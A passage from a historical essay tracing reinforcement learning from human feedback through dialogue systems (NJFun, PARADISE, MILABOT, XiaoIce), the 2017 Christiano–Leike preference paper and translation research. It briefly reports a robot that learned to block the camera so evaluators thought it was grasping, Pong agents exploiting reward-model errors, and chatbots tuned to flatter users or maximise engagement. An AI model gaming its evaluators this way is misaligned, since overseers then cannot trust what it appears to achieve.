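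It would also have learned to please them in the short term. YouTube noticed the problem with clicks in 2011, switched to watch time in 2012 and dates its focus on satisfaction to 2016. Developers of language models could have learned from that experience and moved faster, but OpenAI, after several years of using RLHF, still gave its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings too much influence in 2025.

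## NJFun, MILABOT and rewards for satisfying users in dialogue

Yahoo's program learned within moments whether a visitor had clicked on an article, and its choice for one visitor did not affect the next. Conversations are harder to learn from because each remark changes what the other person says next, and a misunderstanding at the start of a telephone call may not cause problems until the end. Researchers who built dialogue systems therefore used full RL and had to decide what to count as reward for a whole conversation.

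### Conversation as a series of decisions

In 1997 Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini described dialogue as a problem that RL could solve. The state is what the system has found out so far, an action is the next thing to ask or tell, and the reward depends on how the call goes. In a flight-booking service, the state might record that the caller has named a destination but no date, and the actions would include asking for the date and searching for flights. The policy that chooses the actions is called the dialogue manager. Other parts of the system turn speech into text and the chosen action into a sentence, usually by filling in a template.

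Learning by trial and error takes many conversations, and holding them with people is slow and expensive. In 2000 Levin, Pieraccini and a colleague instead trained a flight-booking policy on a simulated caller. They built the simulation by counting how often callers gave each response in each situation.

### PARADISE

Simulated callers cannot provide satisfaction ratings. In 1997, Walker, Litman and two colleagues at AT&T Labs proposed *PARADISE*, a way to work out from real callers' ratings what makes a call satisfying. Their example compared two services for Italian train times. The first asked callers to confirm each detail separately, while the second included the confirmation in its next question. The first made fewer uncorrected mistakes but took about twice as long, and it was unclear which mattered more.

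The method has five steps:

1. People call the system with an assigned task, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, and then fill in a satisfaction survey.
2. The researchers measure how often the system and the caller ended up with the right details, and correct for lucky guesses:

   success = (actual agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If agreement is 79.5% and chance alone would produce 7.9%, success is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.78. Researchers then measure the effort each call takes, such as the total number of utterances and the number spent repairing misunderstandings. They put every measure on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely it varies. Finally, they use linear regression to find the weights that best predict the survey ratings.

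Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data for 16 callers. The regression gave

predicted satisfaction = 0.40 × success − 0.78 × repairs

The formula leaves out the total number of utterances because it added little once repairs were included. The first service was 0.24 standard deviations above average on success but 0.69 above average on repairs, so it scored 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. The second scored +0.44, although it completed fewer tasks.

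Walker and colleagues pointed out that once the weights are known, the formula can predict ratings, so nobody needs to collect them any more. PARADISE is therefore an early, very simple reward model. It gives a whole conversation one score, based on a few measures that researchers chose by hand. It was designed for evaluation, but Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, report that Rieser and Lemon later used it as the reward for training a dialogue policy with RL.

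Walker and colleagues warned against applying PARADISE weights from one task to another. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes later tests that fitted the weights on one system and predicted satisfaction with others. The predictions were much better for one of the new systems than for another, and the method could not distinguish between groups of users. The formula also requires a measure of whether the call succeeded, which is hard to determine unless a researcher has assigned the task. Most studies that evaluate task-oriented dialogue systems still followed PARADISE in 2020, according to *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020).

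### NJFun

Marilyn Walker and Diane Litman of the PARADISE group also worked with Satinder Singh and Michael Kearns of the Cobot team on NJFun, a telephone service that found things to do in New Jersey. Callers had to give an activity, a town and a time of day. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, used RL to settle two questions that designers of such services disagreed on.

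The first choice was whether to ask an open question, such as "How may I help you?", or a narrow one that asks for a single detail. Open questions let callers say everything at once, but the speech recognizer makes more mistakes on the answers. The second choice was whether to confirm each answer. Confirming catches errors but makes the call longer.

Singh and colleagues summarized the state of a call in seven facts, including which detail NJFun was asking for, how confident the recognizer was, how often NJFun had already asked, and whether there had been trouble earlier. Only 62 combinations could occur. In 42 of them, two actions were reasonable, which makes 2⁴² or about 4.4 trillion possible policies. The researchers fixed every other choice by hand. They trained the system as follows:

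1. Fifty-four AT&T employees from outside the project called NJFun with up to six assigned tasks each, such as finding a winery near Lambertville to visit in the morning. Whenever NJFun had a choice, it picked one of the two actions at random. This produced 311 calls.
2. A call earned +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the right activity, town and time, and −1 otherwise.
3. For each action in each state, the researchers counted which states came next. These counts served as a model of how callers respond.
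4. They calculated the value of each action from the states it led to:

   value of an action = Σ (probability of the next state × value of the best action there)

5. The new policy took the action with the higher value in each state.

Suppose that NJFun has recognized a town with medium confidence. If it asks for confirmation, three quarters of calls reach a state worth 0.6 and the rest reach one worth 0.1, so confirming is worth 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.475. If it moves on, half the calls reach a state worth 0.8 and half reach one worth −0.4, so moving on is worth 0.2. NJFun should confirm. (These numbers are invented.)

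The policy NJFun learned began with an open question and asked narrower ones if it had to ask again. It confirmed mainly when the recognizer's confidence was low, but where it drew the line depended on the detail and on how the call had gone so far. Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to the new version:

| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
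| Partial credit for correct details (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Caller's verdict: bad, so-so or good (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "Easy to find the place that I wanted" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Would use NJFun regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The improvement in completed tasks narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it came after callers had some practice. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on each caller's last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though that drop could be due to chance. The baseline system also chose at random rather than following a good hand-written policy. Singh and colleagues estimated that the learned policy would beat most of the standard fixed policies, but they based the estimate for each fixed policy on only 5 to 15 calls that happened to match it.

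NJFun asked callers for their opinion at the end of every call, so Singh and colleagues could have trained on human ratings, as they noted. They instead trained on task completion, which they could calculate from the system's logs. Task completion improved but callers' opinions did not, which shows on a small scale that a system can get better at the goal it is trained on without pleasing people more.

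### Keeping several guesses open

NJFun's state held only the latest answer for each detail and a rough level of confidence in it. A better manager would keep several guesses and accumulate evidence about them. Steve Young of Cambridge University and others developed this idea using partially observable Markov decision processes. In their approach, the state is a probability for each thing the caller might want, and the policy uses those probabilities to choose an action.

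Suppose a caller is equally likely to want Lambertville or Morristown. The recognizer outputs "Lambertville" 70% of the time when the caller says Lambertville, and 20% of the time when the caller says Morristown. If it outputs "Lambertville" once, the probability of Lambertville becomes 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10), or 78%. If the system asks again and gets the same output, the probability rises to 92%. The method determines how to act on uncertain speech, but somebody still has to supply the reward.

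### Asking callers only when the answer is useful

The usual reward in such systems was a bonus for success and a small penalty for each turn. Su and colleagues, a Cambridge group that included Young, used

reward = 20 (if the call succeeded) − number of turns

A successful call of eight turns earns 12, and a failed one of the same length earns −8. The hard part was deciding whether a call had succeeded. Su and colleagues give the example of a paid caller who had to find an expensive English restaurant and ask for its phone number and address. The caller forgot to ask for the address but rated the call a success, although it was a failure under the rules of the task. An earlier Cambridge study discarded every call where the caller's rating didn't match the result under the rules. This throws away data, and it can't be done when callers haven't been assigned a task.

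Several groups had tried to learn the reward from people's judgments of recorded dialogues. In 2014 Layla El Asri and colleagues used annotated dialogues to enrich the reward and so speed up learning. In 2012 Sugiyama and colleagues had users rank pairs of dialogues, which brought the comparisons of preference-based RL into dialogue research. Su and colleagues agreed that people are better at comparing than at scoring, but they considered ranking pairs too costly for real services. They asked callers only whether the call had succeeded, and only when the answer would help. Their service gave information by telephone about some 150 restaurants and other venues in Cambridge. After each call it did the following:

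1. A neural network compressed the whole call into 64 numbers. The network had learned to do this from 8,565 recorded calls, without any ratings, by trying to reconstruct each call from its compressed form.
2. A reward model estimated the probability that the call had succeeded, by comparing it with earlier calls that callers had judged. It was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also calculates how uncertain its own estimate is.
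3. If the probability fell in a middle band, the service asked the caller and added the answer to its collection. Otherwise it relied on the estimate.
4. The RL algorithm updated the policy with the resulting reward.

The probability in step 2 is

P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the bell-curve function from Thurstone's and Wilson's models, μ is the estimate and σ² its uncertainty. With μ = 1.5 and no uncertainty, the probability is 93%. With the same μ and an uncertainty of 3, because few earlier calls were similar, it drops to 77%. If the service asks whenever the probability lies between 15% and 85%, it asks about the second call and not the first. The model also assumed that some callers' answers would be wrong.

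Su and colleagues reported that this greatly reduced the number of ratings they needed and made learning less sensitive to bad ones. The reward model could supply rewards without asking callers every time, which Cobot could not do. By May 2016, a group with no stated interest in AI safety was training a reward model and a policy together on real users' judgments of conversations, though the policy chose among only 20 actions and its wording came from templates. Su and colleagues also cited work on preference-based RL and Christian Daniel's robot that learned to grasp from ratings, so these methods did spread between fields.

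### Chatbots without a task

A chatbot that makes small talk has no task to complete, so its designers need some other reward. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wrote one by hand. Their policy was a neural network that wrote its own replies word by word. They first trained it to imitate recorded conversations, then ran RL while two copies of it talked to each other. The reward was a weighted sum of three parts:

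- *Ease of answering.* A reply earned more if it was unlikely to draw a dull response. The measure was the negative logarithm of the probability of a dull response, so a reply that drew one with a probability of 1% earned twice as much as a reply that drew one with a probability of 10% (4.6 against 2.3).
- *Information flow.* A speaker lost reward for repeating itself from one turn to the next.
- *Coherence.* A reply earned more if the original network considered it a likely response to the previous turns, and considered those turns likely given the reply.

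The coherence part of the reward was included because a policy could otherwise earn high rewards with ungrammatical or irrelevant replies. Like the drift penalty in RLHF, it penalizes text to which the original model assigns low probability. With a text generator, RL and something like a drift penalty, this system had most of the ingredients of RLHF, but it lacked the human judgments. Its reward expressed the designers' theory of good conversation, which has obvious flaws. For example, a blunt insult could earn a high reward because it might well get a lively response and it repeats nothing.

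Microsoft's XiaoIce, released in China in 2014, took its reward from its users' behavior. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) describes it as having the character of a 19-year-old woman and over 180 skills. Zhou, Li and Gao (2018) report in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that it had over 660 million users. They treated chatting as a decision process and optimized XiaoIce for conversation turns per session, a measure of how long people kept talking to it. The average reached 23, which they say is more than other chatbots achieve and more than people do with each other.

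Su's restaurant service lost a point for every turn, whereas XiaoIce was designed for as many turns as possible. Each choice suits its purpose, but maximizing turns has the same weakness as maximizing watch time on YouTube. XiaoIce's longest session in China lasted 7,151 turns, or more than 29 hours, and *From Eliza to XiaoIce* presents such sessions as a sign of its value to users.

### MILABOT and its 22 ways to reply

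In 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams to build a chatbot that could talk about popular subjects through Alexa speakers. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, the University of Montreal's entry. The team, which included Joelle Pineau and Yoshua Bengio, said its main motivation was to advance AI research.

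MILABOT contained 22 programs that each proposed a reply. Some filled in templates, others searched for suitable sentences in Reddit comments, film subtitles, newspaper comments or Donald Trump's tweets, and one wrote follow-up questions word by word. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the proposals included a fact about the names of male and female rabbits, "bye doggie", and "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits." MILABOT chose the last one. The researchers used human judgments and RL to train the policy that made these choices.

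The MILABOT researchers first showed crowd workers a conversation and four possible replies, and asked them to score each reply from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent). They collected 199,678 scores and found that workers overrated bland replies that would fit almost any conversation. One such reply is acceptable, but a string of them is tedious, and workers who judged one reply at a time did not experience the whole conversation. The researchers therefore lowered every 5 to a 4 for the four programs that produced most of the bland replies, and took a point off any reply made up entirely of very common words.

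A neural network then learned to predict the scores from 1,458 features of the conversation and the reply. It estimated the probability of each score, and its prediction was the average score, weighted by those probabilities. On replies it had not seen in training, its predictions had a 0.40 correlation with the workers' scores. When it chose the replies, workers had rated about 8% of its choices excellent, more than double the share when simple rules chose. But they had rated 46% poor or very poor, partly because the 22 programs often proposed no good reply.

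MILABOT had to satisfy Alexa users rather than crowd workers, and users could score a conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. The researchers therefore fitted a second model to 4,340 scored conversations to predict these scores. They called it a reward model, the term developers of language models use now. Its predictions were poor, with a correlation of 0.19 with users' scores and a mean squared error of 0.96, barely better than the 0.99 from guessing the average score every time. Serban and colleagues blamed the small amount of data and the many influences on a score that have nothing to do with the replies, such as speech recognition errors, the user's mood and whether the user was a child.

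### Five policies and a simple rule

The researchers trained five policies from these two sources of judgment:

- *Crowd scores* picked the reply with the highest score predicted from the crowd workers' judgments, without RL.
- *Crowd scores plus reward model* adjusted that network to match the reward model's predictions.
- *RL on user scores* raised the probability of replies from recorded conversations that users had scored highly. It divided the score among the replies, so a score of 4 for a conversation with ten replies gave 0.4 to each. A reply that got an angry response received 0.
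- *RL on the reward model* was the same, with the reward model's predictions in place of the users' scores.
- *RL in simulation* learned from imaginary conversations, with the crowd-score network supplying the reward.

The simulation used recorded conversations, so it didn't need a program that could talk like a person. It classified the user's last remark by type (10 possibilities, such as a greeting or a question about politics), mood (3) and whether it was generic (2), which gave 60 combinations. The program picked a recorded conversation that matched the current combination, and the policy chose a reply to it. The reward was the reply's predicted crowd score minus 3, so replies predicted to score below "acceptable" received a negative reward. Another model, trained on about 500,000 recorded exchanges, then predicted the next combination, and the cycle repeated with a different conversation.

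In late July and early August 2017, each Alexa user who started a conversation got one of the five policies at random, or a simple hand-written rule. About 200 users scored each. The researchers left out scores from returning users:

| Policy | Average user score | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 2.86 | 31.8 |
| Crowd scores | 2.80 | 34.9 |
| Crowd scores plus reward model | 2.74 | 27.8 |
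| RL on user scores | 2.86 | 37.5 |
| RL on the reward model | 2.84 | 34.6 |
| RL in simulation | 3.15 | 30.3 |

RL in simulation scored significantly higher than all the others. Its score was above the 2.92 average for all semi-final teams but below the finalists' 3.31. The policy with the longest conversations was not the one users liked best, which is evidence against using XiaoIce's measure as a stand-in for satisfaction. Some of the extra turns may have come from frustrated users repeating themselves.

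The comparison between the first and last of the five policies matters most for the history of RLHF. Both used the same network trained on human scores. The first picked the reply with the highest score, as TAMER picked its actions, while the last used RL to maximize the scores over a conversation. The RL policy chose bland replies less often and took more risks with facts and newspaper comments. Its advantage of 0.35 points suggests that RL can improve on simply picking the reply that a reward model scores highest.

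But this evidence is fragile. In two further tests that August, Serban and colleagues compared only the two strongest RL policies. RL on user scores did better in the first test (3.06 against 2.92) and RL in simulation did better in the second (3.06 against 3.03), but neither difference was significant. They suggested that children had gone back to school and that adults were less tolerant of risky replies, but the earlier result may also have been partly luck. They did not test the crowd-score policy again.

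### Whether MILABOT was independent of OpenAI's work

MILABOT was a chatbot that learned reward functions from human judgments and trained a policy on them with RL. Its paper appeared in September 2017, the same month as Deep TAMER, so the Montreal group could also have known of Christiano's paper and been influenced by it. They did not cite it, but someone on the team may still have read it. The conversations for the RL on user scores took place between 30 June and 24 July 2017, shortly after Christiano's paper came out (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*).

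The Montreal group had a closer precedent, however. In 2016 Zhou Yu and colleagues trained a chatbot's dialogue manager with RL in simulated conversations with an older chatbot, A.L.I.C.E., using a reward function learned from crowd workers' annotations. Serban and colleagues discuss this work and report that it made replies more appropriate and kept conversations on a topic for longer. Yu's system is better evidence than MILABOT that dialogue researchers would have combined a reward model with RL on their own, because it came out before Christiano's paper.

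Yu's policy chose among strategies for responding, and MILABOT's chose among finished replies. Human judgments did not change how a program wrote in either case. Most of MILABOT's programs copied existing sentences, and the RL adjusted only a few weights in the network that ranked their replies. The researchers kept the task small because the ranking network had to finish within 150 milliseconds to avoid annoying users, and a few thousand scored conversations were not enough to train much more. They also rejected the method Li and Monroe's group had used, in which two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, because people speak to a chatbot differently from how they speak to other people.

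MILABOT's policy could choose only from about 20 replies, most of them written by people, so like Cobot it needed no limit on drift. A text generator would have needed one, especially with a reward model whose predictions correlated at only 0.19 with users' scores. The researchers who first trained generators on human scores worked mainly on translation and summarization, where a rater can judge a single output without following a whole conversation.

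## The 2017 paper by OpenAI and DeepMind

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to train simulated robots and game players on people's comparisons. It combined the loop of preference-based RL with the deep neural networks that had recently learned to play Atari games. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on it at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. Both companies presented it as AI safety research. The paper came out about two weeks before the MILABOT team began recording the conversations for its RL on user scores.

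### The stated reasons

The researchers began by noting that deep RL had succeeded mainly where a clear reward already existed, but nobody knows how to express scrambling an egg as a function of a robot's sensor readings. Solving this problem, they wrote, would greatly expand what deep RL could do. They also wrote that a system trained on a rough approximation of a goal may score well without doing what people want, and that this difficulty underlay "recent concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". For those concerns they cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a paper on AI safety that Amodei and Christiano had helped to write the year before.

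The companies' announcements emphasized safety. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described removing the need for people to write goal functions as a step towards safe AI, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behavior. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gave the same reason. Later that year, Amodei told *Wired* that the best preparation for bad outcomes was to study "the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today" (quoted in Axios, *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse*, 2017).

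The practical reason alone would have justified the experiments, and Wirth's and Akrour's groups had justified theirs on similar grounds. The safety motive better explains why two leading deep RL laboratories gave the problem to their safety teams in 2017.

### How the method works

Deep RL needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and no one can watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample and trained a reward model to judge the rest. Three processes ran at the same time, each passing its results to the next without waiting:

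1. The policy acted in the game or simulator, and an RL algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A program cut pairs of clips from this behavior, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person. The person could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The program discarded the last kind of answer.
3. The reward model adjusted its predictions to fit the answers so far.

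As in Wirth's 2016 method, the reward model gave each moment a reward, and a clip's score was the sum of its rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula turned the two clips' scores into the probability that the person would prefer one to the other. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip.

The researchers made several changes to this basic scheme. One was to assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Suppose that A's score is 10 points higher than B's and a tired contractor presses the key for B by mistake. The plain formula gives that answer a probability of about 0.005% and a penalty of 10, enough for one slip to distort the model. With the allowance for random answers, no answer has a probability below 5%, and the penalty cannot exceed 3.

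Another change was to train three reward models instead of one, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and to average their predictions. The program also used the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show. It considered ten times as many pairs as it could show, had each model predict the person's answer, and showed the pairs on which the models disagreed most. For example, it would favor a pair if the models put the chance that a person would prefer clip A at 90%, 50% and 10%, but not if all three put it at 80%.

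The reward model kept changing during training, so the researchers chose RL algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy, much as Wirth's algorithm had done in 2016. Nothing kept the policy close to its starting point over the course of training, since it began with random actions and had no behavior worth preserving.

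### What the contractors did

Games and simulators often leak clues about the goal. If an episode ends whenever a robot falls over, the robot can learn to stay upright without any human help. The researchers therefore hid the ends of episodes from the agents and blacked out the score on the Atari screen, so that the agents had only the human comparisons to guide them.

Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm made most of the comparisons, taking three to five seconds on each. Each experiment took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen", followed by an explanation of what was better in each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, moving right mattered most, and height broke ties. Before judging an Atari game, the contractors had to play it for five minutes.

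These instructions came close to spelling out the programmed reward. The main tests therefore measured how well a known goal passes through a person into a machine, and the contractors' own tastes hardly entered into it. The researchers needed a known goal so that they could score the results, but for a few further tasks they had none:

| Task | Comparisons | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors, and one of the researchers for two tasks | Nearly as good as RL with the programmed reward |
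| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Better than RL in one game, worse in several |
| Hopper doing backflips | 900 | The researchers | Lands upright and repeats |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | The researchers | Moves forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro, a racing game | about 1,300 | The researchers | Mostly succeeds, but changes of background confuse it |

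On the robot tasks, contractors' answers ranged from half as useful as those of a program that knew the true reward to equally useful. In the Ant task, which used a four-legged robot, people's answers worked better than the program's because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The programmed reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. With 1,400 answers from the program, agents did slightly better than agents trained directly on the true reward. The researchers thought this was because the learned reward gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success, so the agent got encouragement earlier.

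The method did less well on Atari games. With 3,300 answers from the program, agents matched or came close to ordinary RL in BeamRider and Pong, but in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved without matching it. Contractors' answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer answers from the program. In Qbert, agents trained on people's answers failed to finish the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are confusing in that game. Leike and colleagues put it more strongly than the paper, writing that in games like Qbert and Breakout the method "failed to work at all". The best result was in Enduro, where an agent that moves at random rarely overtakes a car and so gets almost nothing to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers beat the one trained on the game's own score.

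The results with real people are weaker evidence than they appear, because each comes from a single run, while the other results average three or five. The evidence for the new behaviors is video, which is persuasive for the backflip because anyone can recognize one. Researchers at OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and the resulting flip was clumsier than the one learned from less than an hour of human comparisons.

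### When the judge or the reward model is wrong

One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, because evaluators approved when it appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They could do so because someone had noticed that the robot wasn't grasping the object. Such problems will be harder to notice when the machine's knowledge of the task exceeds the evaluator's.

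A different failure appeared when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and hit the ball back and forth endlessly. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, where the reward model's predictions may be wrong. If the model overestimates the reward in those situations, RL steers the agent towards them. To address this, the researchers collected comparisons throughout training. For Atari, they also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old judgments of clumsy play did not outweigh new ones. The drift penalty in language models addresses the same problem by keeping the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably.

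The researchers also removed other parts of the method one at a time, using the program's answers instead of people's. In some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random. Wilson's group had found careful selection far more efficient in Mountain Car, but not in every problem they tried. Christiano and colleagues called their disagreement criterion a crude approximation and said that one like Akrour's, which estimates how useful an answer would be, would be better in principle.

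"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives mixed evidence on comparisons. The method used them mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores. The researchers also trained the reward model on either comparisons or the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better for the robot tasks, where rewards vary widely in size, but neither was consistently better in Atari. Comparing clips was clearly more useful than comparing single frames, since people need a moment to understand any scene and a slightly longer clip adds little to that time.

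### What they inherited

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback "closely follows" Wilson's. Unlike Wilson's, their clips did not have to start from the same state, so they did not need a simulator that could start from any chosen state. They took the idea of choosing questions by uncertainty from Christian Daniel's work on robot grasping. They acknowledged that TAMER had also learned a reward function, but in much simpler settings. COACH and Pilarski's prosthetic arm learned only while a person was giving feedback, which would be impractical for a game that takes thousands of hours to master.

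"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes its key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep RL and learning much more complex behaviors. Akrour's tasks had at most four degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways to move, while some of the new robots had dozens, and the Atari agents saw only the screen. The paper slightly overstates the contrast by describing the French group's features as hand-coded, since Akrour and colleagues had used a program to create theirs in 2012.

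Short clips made it practical to collect comparisons at this scale. Akrour's experts watched whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues say that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. The first figure is about right, since Akrour and colleagues needed between 2 and 30 comparisons for each task in 2014. The second is harder to check because a program usually played the expert in Akrour's experiments. Teaching Nao, a small humanoid robot, took "a matter of minutes", and five hours of Atari judgments would probably be more than ten times that. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues made the safer claim that comparing whole trajectories would take about ten times as long per comparison as comparing clips.

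The paper's references include Picbreeder, two papers on learning rewards for dialogue systems, and a 2016 paper by Sida Wang and colleagues on learning language through interaction. They include nothing on learned ranking in search, although RankNet had trained a neural network with essentially the same penalty twelve years earlier. Cobot, NJFun and Su's restaurant service are also missing. The researchers took their formula from Bradley and Terry and compared it to Elo chess ratings. The omission of search suggests that a team could arrive at this reward model without drawing on that work. It doesn't prove that the researchers were unaware of it, since authors usually cite the closest work first. Search still had an indirect influence, because Akrour's group fitted its scores with Joachims's RankSVM.

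### How new it seemed at the time

In their published reviews, the NIPS reviewers of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) disagreed about its importance. One thought it would get a lot of attention, while another considered it a trivial extension of earlier methods. A third called its contributions "rather incremental", hesitated to accept a method so close to Wirth's from 2016, and was not convinced by the explanation of why learned rewards sometimes beat true ones. Lambert now lists the 2017 experiments first among the early breakthroughs in RLHF. The paper could be both incremental and important, since a small change in method can matter a great deal if it persuades others to take up the approach.

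The reviewers' doubts are useful evidence about what would have happened without the paper. Experts who saw it in 2017 thought its central step, replacing simple reward functions with deep networks, was obvious. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of one Atari experiment at about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labor at the US minimum wage. A university group could have afforded that, so money does not explain why the preference-based RL researchers had not already taken this step.

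Habit is a better explanation, since those researchers were used to asking for as few answers as possible. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that once labor costs about as much as computing, there is little to gain from asking for fewer judgments. After that, collecting thousands of them from contractors was an ordinary expense. Someone else would probably have reached the same conclusion soon, since deep networks were spreading through RL and Warnell's team built Deep TAMER within months. It is less clear that they would have been as willing to pay for thousands of judgments, which language models turned out to need.

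## Translation and summarization systems trained on human judgments, 2016–2020

The agents that Christiano's team trained could run and steer but could not produce text. Machine translation researchers already had neural networks that produced text, and the larger companies in the field had people to judge the output. If the older traditions were going to bring human feedback to language without help from AI safety, translation was the most likely field, followed closely by summarization.

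### Training on automatic scores

Translation researchers had an automatic substitute for human judgment. BLEU compares a machine's translation with one that a person wrote earlier, counts the words and short phrases they share, and gives a score of up to 100. ROUGE does much the same for summaries. A program can calculate either score millions of times, so either can serve as a reward in training.

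In 2011 Mark Hopkins and Jonathan May tuned translation systems by pairwise comparison. They took two candidate translations of the same sentence, treated the one with the higher BLEU score as better, and trained a classifier to pick it from the difference between the candidates' features. Jain's robot arms learned from people in a similar way. Hopkins and May could have trained on human preferences just by replacing BLEU with a person, although a person could not have judged nearly as many pairs.

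Neural translation systems learned to predict the next word of a human translation from the correct preceding words, but in use they had to continue from their own output, including its mistakes. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with a method called MIXER, which began with ordinary next-word training and gradually introduced reinforcement learning, with the BLEU score of the whole translation as the reward.

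Google also tried RL on the translation system it described in 2016. The RL raised the automatic score, but human raters did not find the translations better. Google had mixed ordinary training into the RL to keep learning stable, which also roughly limits drift. It therefore had a policy that could translate, a working RL method and human ratings showing that the automatic score was the wrong reward. The remaining step was to train on the raters' judgments, and university researchers were the first to work seriously on that problem.

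### One score for one translation

Someone who reads a machine translation online can rate it but usually cannot supply a better one, and the rating covers only the translation shown. This is a contextual bandit problem like Yahoo's, but with far more options. Yahoo's program chose among about 20 articles, while a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word sequences.

From 2015, Artem Sokolov, Stefan Riezler and others developed methods for training translation systems on user judgments instead of human reference translations, which cost much more. In one version, the system translates a sentence, receives a score for that one translation, and adjusts itself in proportion to the score. In another, the user sees two translations and says which is better. Julia Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler adapted the methods to neural networks in 2017.

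In all these experiments, a program simulated the user. It calculated a score such as BLEU from a stored human translation and gave the system only that score or a preference. *APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) reported that the methods needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of feedback or more, even with simulated users who never made a mistake. It attributed this partly to the system using each preference for one adjustment and then discarding it. A reward model can keep learning from the same preference and apply what it learns to new text.

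### How bad can the ratings be?

People's ratings are coarser and less consistent than BLEU. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) tested how much coarseness and inconsistency a translation system could tolerate. They trained networks to translate German and Chinese into English, using about 190,000 sentence pairs for each language. They then gave each network about 165,000 sentences without translations, and a simulated rating for each translation it produced.

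Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm used a second network to predict the rating that a partly finished translation would eventually get. If the actual rating was higher than the prediction, the algorithm made the words that followed more likely, and if it was lower, less likely. The algorithm made this comparison with expectations itself, whereas COACH's designers thought that human trainers did so.

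With undistorted BLEU as the rating, one pass through the sentences raised the average score of the system's translations by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese. On separate test sentences, the gains were 1.82 and 0.86. Ordinary training on reference translations of the same sentences raised test scores by 1.48 and 1.18, so ratings were about as useful as reference translations. But over 95% of the rated sentences had already appeared in the first stage of training, so the system was mostly improving on sentences it had already been trained on.

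Nguyen and colleagues then distorted the ratings in three ways:

- *Coarseness.* They rounded each score to a fixed number of levels. Six levels worked as well as a continuous scale, and even a plain good-or-bad verdict still produced gains.
- *Inconsistency.* They measured how much real people had disagreed about 7,200 translations. If the average rating was 50 out of 100, individual ratings commonly fell anywhere between 20 and 80. Random errors of this size cut the gains by about 30%.
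- *Harshness or generosity.* They raised each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to some power. With a power of 4, a translation worth 0.3 gets 0.3⁴ = 0.008, which is hardly distinguishable from nothing. Only this extreme harshness did serious damage.

These results suggested that real ratings would work, but the simulation calculated every rating from the translation's BLEU score before distorting it, so the ratings always reflected quality to some degree. Facebook was by then inviting its users to rate translations from one to five stars, and nobody had established that such ratings measured translation quality.

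### The ratings of eBay's customers

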